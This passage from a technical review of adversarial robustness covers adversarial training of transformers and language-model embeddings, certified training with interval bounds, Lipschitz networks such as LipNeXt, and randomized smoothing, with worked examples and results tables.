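| base size | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| base size | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| large | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| large | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The base model has a third as many parameters as Wang and colleagues' network but is slightly more robust. The large model beat Bartoldson and colleagues' best model by 1.3 points in robust accuracy and two points in clean accuracy. Most of its lead over the base model came from training five times as long. Wu and colleagues kept the final network rather than stopping early, so robust overfitting was apparently no longer a serious problem with this much data.

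The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered. The base transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with the standard optimizer for convolutional networks, but 94.4% with a newer one called Lion. Lion barely changed a convolutional network's results, so it doesn't explain the transformers' advantage. Still, the best results rose only from 70.7% to 73.7% and then to 75.0%, which fits the prediction of slow growth.

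### Training on altered text embeddings

Adversarial training also works on language models if the attack changes a text's embeddings instead of its words. Cohen and colleagues used this to fine-tune models on small datasets. Their basic method, SDBN, applies FGSM to embeddings. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, moves every number in them by 0.0001 in the direction that increases the loss, and trains on the result.

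The experiments combined SDBN with methods that train only a small part of the model. LoRA trains small added matrices, BitFit trains only the constant terms in each layer, and adapter methods train small extra modules. The table shows how many percentage points SDBN added to accuracy on a small set of bank customers' questions.

| What fine-tuning changes | Unaltered text | Word replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
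|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA matrices | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| constant terms (BitFit) | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| all weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

These gains are large, except when fine-tuning changes all the weights. But in every row, accuracy rose most on unaltered text, so the gap between accuracy on unaltered and altered text grew. The models therefore mainly learned the task better from few examples and didn't become less sensitive to changed wording.

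Stability in the embedding space covers a reworded text only if that text's embedding lies inside the ball. Replacing a word replaces every number in its embedding, and many of those numbers usually change by far more than 0.0001. Cohen and colleagues plotted sentence embeddings in two dimensions and found that most sentences with changed words stayed close to the original, while many with typing errors landed far away. But a two-dimensional plot can make distant points look close, so it is weak evidence that the ball covers word changes.

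Embedding-space training has clear limits against typing errors. On a task of identifying how two words are related, deleting a character lowered a LoRA model's accuracy from 89.8% to 60.7%. Embedding-space training raised this only to 60.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

A second version, SDBN-h, also trains on real typing errors. It lists every possible single-character edit, uses the gradient to estimate which one would raise the loss most, and trains on the edited text. Accuracy on text with a deleted character rose to 65.1%, and accuracy on text with two swapped characters rose from 56.8% to 62.8%. This version is meant to handle edits that move the embedding far, but the gradient estimate is least reliable for those edits, so computing each edit's loss directly might work better.

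SDBN-p uses another language model to write several reworded versions of each training text, measures the loss on each, and trains on the version with the highest loss. Cohen and colleagues developed it because embedding changes helped less when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a label. On questions about tweets, with 200 training examples, SDBN-p raised the score from 68.1 to 80.8 on unaltered text and from 51.6 to 65.6 on text with deleted characters.

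All these tests used ordinary errors and word changes, without searching for the wording that would most degrade the tested model's predictions. They are good evidence that the methods help with messy text, but an attacker who can try many wordings may still find one that fools the model.

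## Proving stability with bounds and Lipschitz networks

Adversarial training can't prove that a prediction is stable, because the attack it trains on may miss the worst change. For any input and any perturbation set S,

loss under an attack ≤ worst loss over S ≤ any proven upper bound on the loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations an attack finds, but that loss can be small even when another perturbation in the allowed set S causes a large one. Proving stability requires an upper bound on the loss over all perturbations in S.

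In practice, a network's accuracy under attack can be far higher than the accuracy that can be proved. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a strong proof method, with up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. For a similar network trained at 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0%. Both networks may well be stable on many of the undecided images, but these tests cannot identify which ones.

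A network of the same design, trained at 2/255 to make proofs easier, had 70.7% accuracy under attack and 64.4% certified accuracy. How much of a network's robustness can be proved therefore depends heavily on how it is trained.

### Verification and certification

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a budget, and tries to prove the prediction stable. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a proof or returns a change that flips the label. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown" for a stable prediction.

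Brau and colleagues use "certification" for a slightly different task, in which a program takes only the classifier and the input and returns a radius within which the prediction can't change. A complete verifier can also find such a radius by repeatedly testing budgets, raising or lowering the budget after each result, but each test may be slow.

Complete verification is slow because of the ReLUs. If each ReLU in a network stays either on or off for all inputs in S, the network is linear there and the dual-norm formula gives the exact worst case. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative within S is unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With 30 unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^30 combinations, about a billion, and image networks can have thousands of unstable ReLUs. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves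 every instance in time polynomial in the network's size.

Modern verifiers use branch and bound to avoid most of these combinations. They first find a quick-to-compute bound on the worst score gap. If that bound is too loose to prove stability, they split one unstable ReLU into its two cases and compute a tighter bound for each. They repeat this until they have proved every case, found a successful attack or run out of time.

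Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the time limit. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) needed 1,311 hours to verify a selection of CIFAR-10 networks from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. Most of the extra time had been spent on images that the verifier couldn't settle even with the longer limit.

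### Interval bounds, neuron by neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest incomplete method. It starts with the range of each input value and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, let μ be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r their half-widths. The outgoing ranges have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

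An invented example network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one score, which is positive if the predicted label is correct. The input is (0.6, 0.4) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1.

| Quantity | Formula | True range | Range from IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| input x₁ | | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| input x₂ | | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| neuron 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| neuron 2 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
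| score | neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The score is always positive, so the prediction is stable, but IBP can't prove it. IBP bounds each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same input. Its lower limit of −0.1 combines the lowest value of neuron 1, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest value of neuron 2, which requires x₁ = 0.7. At a budget of 0.05, the computed range is 0.1 to 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

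The error can grow quickly with depth. If every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, each layer can widen the ranges by a factor of 10, and five layers can widen them by a factor of 100,000. IBP is therefore nearly useless on an ordinary deep network.

### Training on the upper bound

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss computed from the worst scores that the bounds allow. With several classes, the worst score gap is the lower bound on the true class's score minus the upper bound on a competing class's score.

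With the loss log(1 + e^(−score)), the network above has a loss of 0.554 on the unaltered input, a true worst loss of 0.644 and an IBP bound of 0.744. Suppose training changes neuron 1 to 2·x₂ and sets the weights of neuron 2 to zero. The score stays the same for every allowed input, so the network is no more stable than before. But IBP now gives the score's exact range, 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the bound on the loss to 0.644 and proves that the prediction is stable.

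Training on interval bounds thus favours networks in which neurons don't cancel each other's changes. This limits what the network can represent and lowers clean accuracy. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 2/255 has 67.5% clean accuracy, compared with 88.2% for De Palma's adversarially trained network of the same general design. To keep training stable, practitioners usually start with the ordinary loss and gradually raise the perturbation budget.

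### Why looser bounds can train better

Many bounds tighter than IBP enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and track how later neurons depend on the inputs. Tighter bounds prove far more predictions stable on a trained network, so one would expect them to work better in training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared several on an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They measured tightness by how many predictions each method proved stable on an ordinary network, over a range of budgets.

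| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound gave the best result. Jovanović and colleagues proved that this couldn't happen with a perfect optimizer if one bound is always tighter than another. The tighter bound certifies everything the looser one does on a given network, so its best network must be at least as good. The worse results from tighter bounds must therefore come from the search for good weights.

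They found two obstacles, neither of which affects IBP. First, some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, for example, uses one of two lines as the lower limit of an unstable ReLU, depending on whether the input range extends further below zero or above it. For a range of −1 to 0.99, the lower limit is 0. For a range of −1 to 1.01, it is the line y = x, which goes down to −1. A tiny weight update can cause this jump, and the gradient just before it doesn't reflect the coming change. The second obstacle is sensitivity, meaning that the loss responds to weight changes in a strongly nonlinear way, so a gradient is informative only for very small steps.

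The looseness of interval bounds also matters less than it appears to from the table, because training a network on these bounds makes them tighter for that network, as in the two-neuron example.

A later paper, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), supports the optimization explanation. Its method averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. Training with tight bounds then beat the leading methods in many settings when the network design was the same. One version of the method doesn't need gradients, but it is much slower than the gradient-based one.

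### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most successful recent methods train on a mixture of the loss under attack, which is a lower bound on the worst loss, and the interval bound, which is an upper bound. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum, with weight 1 − α on the loss under attack and α on the interval bound. SABR finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. Neither method gives a true upper bound on the worst loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network's predictions are stable. A complete verifier has to prove that after training, so training only has to produce a network that the verifier can handle.

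Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained, so it is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student imitates the values in the teacher's last internal layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's label probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

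(1 − α) · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x + δ) ) + α · (interval bound on the student's loss)

The attack δ targets the student, which has to give the altered image the same probabilities as the teacher gives the unaltered one. This sets a finite target for the gaps between the student's scores. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, the student's score for "dog" should exceed its score for "cat" by log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so training with it pushes the scores apart without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with bounds.

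The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes. All the networks use ReLUs except SortNet.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

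At 2/255, De Palma trained each network six times and found that distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, both by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, only clean accuracy improved.

It is less clear which form of distillation is better. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.8%. But they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist reached 64.6% in De Palma's own experiments. AD-CERT seems to have slightly higher certified accuracy but somewhat lower clean accuracy.

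Differences of half a point mean little. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched for the settings of IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and the older CROWN-IBP that gave the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. Earlier papers had tuned the older methods badly. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over the best published result. At 8/255, all four methods were about equally good, and there had been almost no progress since the first IBP networks.

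They also examined the common practice of choosing settings based on test set results. Settings chosen on separate validation images always did worse on the test set, so many published figures are probably too high.

At 8/255, even the best certified accuracy in the table is far below the 75.0% that Wu and colleagues' vision transformer achieved under attack. Part of that gap comes from the much smaller networks and datasets used in certified training. SortNet's lead suggests that the ReLU design also contributes, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this budget. SortNet instead builds every neuron from ℓ∞ distances, which can't change by more than the input moves, so the whole network has a known Lipschitz constant of 1.

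### The Lipschitz certificate

A known Lipschitz constant L makes certification almost free. The certified detectors described earlier relied on the fact that an ℓ2 change of size ε can shift the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε. The factor √2 comes from the attacker's best strategy. The change moves the whole list of scores by at most L·ε, and the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the winning score and raise a competing one by L·ε/√2 each. The label can't change as long as the total is less than the margin, so the prediction is stable within a radius of

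margin / (√2·L)

The program only has to run the network once and read the margin from its output. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Papers usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This prediction is certified at the first two radii but not the third.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for every ℓp norm, in which only the factor changes. Under ℓ∞, the factor is 2 instead of √2 because both scores can move by the full L·ε.

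The margin alone is not enough to judge stability. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero after a move of about 0.07 in the direction they tested. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 and a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The certificate requires a value of L that is both correct and small. Xu and Sivaranjani note that computing the exact constant of a given network is NP-hard. An upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the constants of the network's layers, because each layer can magnify a change by at most its own constant. The ℓ2 constant of a ReLU is 1, and that of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

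For ordinary networks, this product is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return the original input, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what it could be, and each further pair of layers like this shrinks it by another factor of 4.

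Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product of the norms equal to 1, but it can shrink some inputs so much that the network can hardly use them. The first layer in the example would keep its first input and reduce its second to a quarter of its size. Five such layers would reduce the second input to about a thousandth.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they preserve the length of every vector. In two dimensions, they are the rotations and reflections. A stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and loses no information. Most networks built from them also replace the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an operation that preserves lengths, such as sorting the values in pairs.

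Brau and colleagues divide the methods for keeping weights orthogonal, or nearly so, by where they impose the constraint.

- **In the loss.** Training adds a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if the matrix W is orthogonal. The classification loss pulls against the penalty, so W ends up close to orthogonal but not exactly there. The true constant may then be slightly above 1.
- **In the network.** Training adjusts free parameters θ, and a formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and the exponential gives a rotation by that angle. Every θ is allowed, so ordinary gradient descent works, but the formula adds computation to every training step. For convolutions, several methods also need Fourier transforms.
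- **In the optimizer.** The weights start out orthogonal and every update keeps them so. In two dimensions, the optimizer turns the rotation by a small angle instead of adding a correction to its entries.

The last approach needs care, because simply adding the correction makes the matrix grow. Each turn of 0.1 radians made this way stretches vectors by about 0.5%, so a thousand turns would stretch them to about 145 times their original length.

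### Losses that enlarge the margin

Orthogonal layers make a network certifiable, but the training loss must also enlarge the network's margins to make it robust. If the margins are close to zero, the certificates are correct but useless, because they cover only tiny input changes.

A prediction is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds √2·L·ε. The simplest suitable loss is the shortfall, √2·L·ε minus the margin, or zero if the margin is large enough. Another common choice subtracts √2·L·ε from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, which trains the network to score the true class higher than the others by at least that much. Subtracting more usually increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

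The GloRo method adds an "abstain" class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·L·ε. Suppose "dog" has a score of 1.5 and "cat" 1.0, with L = 1. At a radius of ε = 72/255, "abstain" scores 1.40, so "dog" still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. At ε = 108/255, "abstain" has the highest score, 1.60. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including "abstain", directly rewards certified predictions.

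Later losses focus training on the harder cases. EMMA adapts the required margin for each competing class to the current image, so training concentrates on the classes that are close. The loss for a network called BRONet reduces the pressure on images whose margin is already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

### LipNeXt: certified networks with billions of parameters

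Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger helped little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by enforcing the Lipschitz constraint in the optimizer and removing convolutions.

Exact orthogonal updates require the matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. But large networks train with small steps, and for a small matrix A, the first three terms of the exponential's series, I + A + A²/2, give an almost exact result. The remaining errors accumulate, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

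A network without convolutions needs another way to combine neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one of the grids of values inside the network) preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, either +1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10 this gave 85.0% clean accuracy, compared with 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted.

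The table shows CIFAR-10 results. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
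| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy at every radius and equal accuracy on clean images. Without synthetic data, the larger LipNeXt gains clean accuracy but loses certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255, a loss Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Training on added images from a diffusion model fixes this, as it does for adversarial training. Even then, the extra size mostly improves clean accuracy. The largest network beats BRONet by 5.5 points on clean images but by only 1.3 points at 108/255.

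Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so the figures in each ImageNet row come from more than one network.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
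| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at a radius of 1 is large, but the comparison is with a much smaller network. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet trained on synthetic images, even though LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt didn't use synthetic images here and might improve with them. Its simple operations also make its size practical. On eight graphics processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

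In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper than 32 layers added less than one percentage point.

### Why ℓ2 certificates can't be compared with ℓ∞ 8/255

LipNeXt's 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and AD-CERT's 35.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 measure robustness to different sets of input changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the ℓ2 radius of 0.141, but the ℓ2 radius allows a larger change to any single input value.

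To cover the whole ℓ∞ set, a Lipschitz network with L = 1 would need a margin of at least √2 × 1.74, or about 2.5. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the same amount, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers changes of only about 0.65/255 per value, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A radius of 1 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph also covers less than one step per value. These certificates therefore cover only very faint changes if the attacker can alter the whole picture, and are more useful against changes confined to a few pixels.

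### Errors in the proof itself

The certificate's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's published code that found serious flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

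Another risk comes from the power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. If each of 30 layers has a true spectral norm of 1.01 but an estimated norm of 1.00, the product of the norms is about 1.35 instead of 1.00, and every certified radius is 35% too large. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching the norm from above. LipNeXt doesn't use the power method, but it trains with low-precision numbers, so its matrices may not be exactly orthogonal. Before relying on the certificates, a builder should recompute an upper bound for every layer of the finished network at high precision.

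### Certificates for segmentation and text

The same certificate works for tasks with many outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and to flip several pixels at once, an attack's squared ℓ2 norm must be at least the sum of their squared radii. Suppose the four least stable pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the attack's ℓ2 norm is limited to 0.25. The squared radii of the first three add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06, which is within the limit of 0.25² = 0.0625. Including the fourth would bring the total to 0.15, so the attack can flip at most three pixels.

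The program only has to sort the pixels by radius, so certification took less than 0.1 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. Massena and colleagues found that this was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input.

For text, researchers have replaced the ℓ2 length with a version of edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. A single run of the network is then enough to prove that no attack with fewer than a certain number of edits can change the label. Edit distance fits typing errors much better than a ball around the text's embedding.

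### Why standard attention has no certificate

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, rely on attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of tokens, such as words or image patches, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so a change in one token is multiplied by the size of the others.

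The smallest example has two tokens, each a single number, with every learned weight equal to 1. If the first token is 0 and the second is t, the output for the first token is t/2, and its slope with respect to the first token is 1/2 + t²/4. The slope is 1.5 for t = 2, 25.5 for t = 10, and about 2,500 for t = 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for every t. Limiting the size of the tokens would give a finite constant, but it could be too large for useful certificates. The normalization in standard transformers causes a similar problem because it divides by the spread of a token's values, which magnifies changes without limit as that spread approaches zero.

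Researchers have replaced the product with a squared distance between tokens. This has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the input gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component with a bounded version, mainly to make training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers most robust to attack are now vision transformers, but anyone who wants a deterministic Lipschitz proof has to give up standard attention, as LipNeXt does. Builders who keep standard attention can either accept test results without a proof or use a method such as randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on the network's design.

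## Proving stability by averaging over random noise

The proofs in the previous section follow a change through the layers of a network, so they succeed mainly on networks that someone built or trained to make proofs easy. Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's design. It makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label. The network that labels the copies is called the base classifier f, and the vote as a whole is the smoothed classifier g:

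g(x) = the label that f(x + noise) is most likely to return

The noise is Gaussian, meaning every input value gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

### The theorem

The standard guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose f gives the label A to at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies of x, and gives no other label to more than a share p_B. Then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of x smaller than

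R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. In practice, people assume that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. It falls to 0.42 at p = 0.80 and to 0.13 at p = 0.60.

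As the first section showed, networks that classify noisy images well can still fail under attack. In those tests the network classified the attacked image directly, so the attacker needed only one misclassified point. When the prediction is a vote over noisy copies, the attacker has to move the whole cloud of copies until A no longer leads. The cloud has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, so with σ = 0.5 a change of length 0.1 moves it by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

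### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

For two labels and a fixed change δ, the proof assumes only that f labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as A. It then uses the worst case, which is the classifier that fits this fact and labels the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ as A.

The worst classifier assigns A to points that are common in the old cloud but rare in the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore labels everything up to some distance in that direction as A and everything beyond it as the other class. This classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. A share p of the old cloud lies on the A side if the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.

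After the move, A's share of the vote is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes. The share reaches 50% when the change is 1.16 long, which is the radius in the theorem.

Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues showed that no one can prove a larger radius than their R without knowing more about f, because the linear classifier changes its answer just outside R. For a two-class linear model, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

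For other models, R can be much smaller than the distance over which g's prediction stays the same. Suppose f takes a single number as input and returns B inside a narrow interval and A everywhere else. If σ = 1 and A gets 51% of the votes at the centre of the interval, the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.025 there. But moving away from the centre in either direction gives A more votes, so g returns A everywhere.

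A second, later proof connects smoothing to the Lipschitz certificates in the previous section. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, its value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the input must move a distance of at least 1.16 for the value to fall from 2.33 to zero.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. The procedure by Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

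1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share p. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies because a label can lead in a small sample by chance. If step 1 picks the wrong label, that label will usually get less than half of the votes in the larger sample, and the program will abstain.

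Suppose the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5. The lower bound is about 98.9%, and the radius is 1.14 instead of the 1.16 that the observed 99% would give. If it gets 99 of 100 votes, the bound is only 91.1% and the radius falls to 0.67.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, because some label that f gives very rarely might be missing from the sample. After n identical votes, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which sets a ceiling on the radius:

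| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

Using ten times as many noisy copies cuts the maximum probability that unseen labels could still have to a tenth. But the radius grows slowly, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks so fast that a tail with a tenth of the probability begins only slightly further out. The last tenfold increase in the table adds 0.26 to the radius.

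### Abstaining for lack of votes

A system in use often needs only the label, and predicting a label takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues used a simpler procedure that returns the leading label if its lead over the second is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over the same range, so the smoothed classifier gets most of the images it had abstained on wrong.

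The classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call, and adding more noisy copies usually settles it. A rejection rule or detector instead refuses an input because it looks suspicious, and running it again on the same input doesn't help. The vote can be clear for an altered image and may be too close for an unaltered one near a decision boundary.

An attacker can still make the system abstain. A change slightly shorter than R can leave the right label with just over half of the votes, so g is still correct, but a vote of 100 copies usually can't establish that. In a two-way vote, a label needs 67 of the 100 votes to pass the test at α = 0.001, and a label with a true share of 80% almost always gets them. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the share stays above 80% only for changes of up to 0.74, so the system reliably gives an answer within that radius rather than the certified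 radius of 1.16.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise increases the maximum radius that can be certified but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each noise level and ran certification on 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The last five columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Ceiling on radius | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
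|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceilings on what the procedure can prove, so they don't mean that every prediction is unstable. Clean accuracy falls by 23 points from the lowest noise level to the highest.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each input. Picking the best σ for each image without further checks would invalidate the certificate, because an attacker who changes the image could also change the choice of σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate holds as long as σ stays the same throughout the certified ball. The method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and to certify a radius within which that choice can't change. The final radius is the smaller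 of this radius and the classifier's own certified radius, and each of the two steps gets half of the allowed failure probability.

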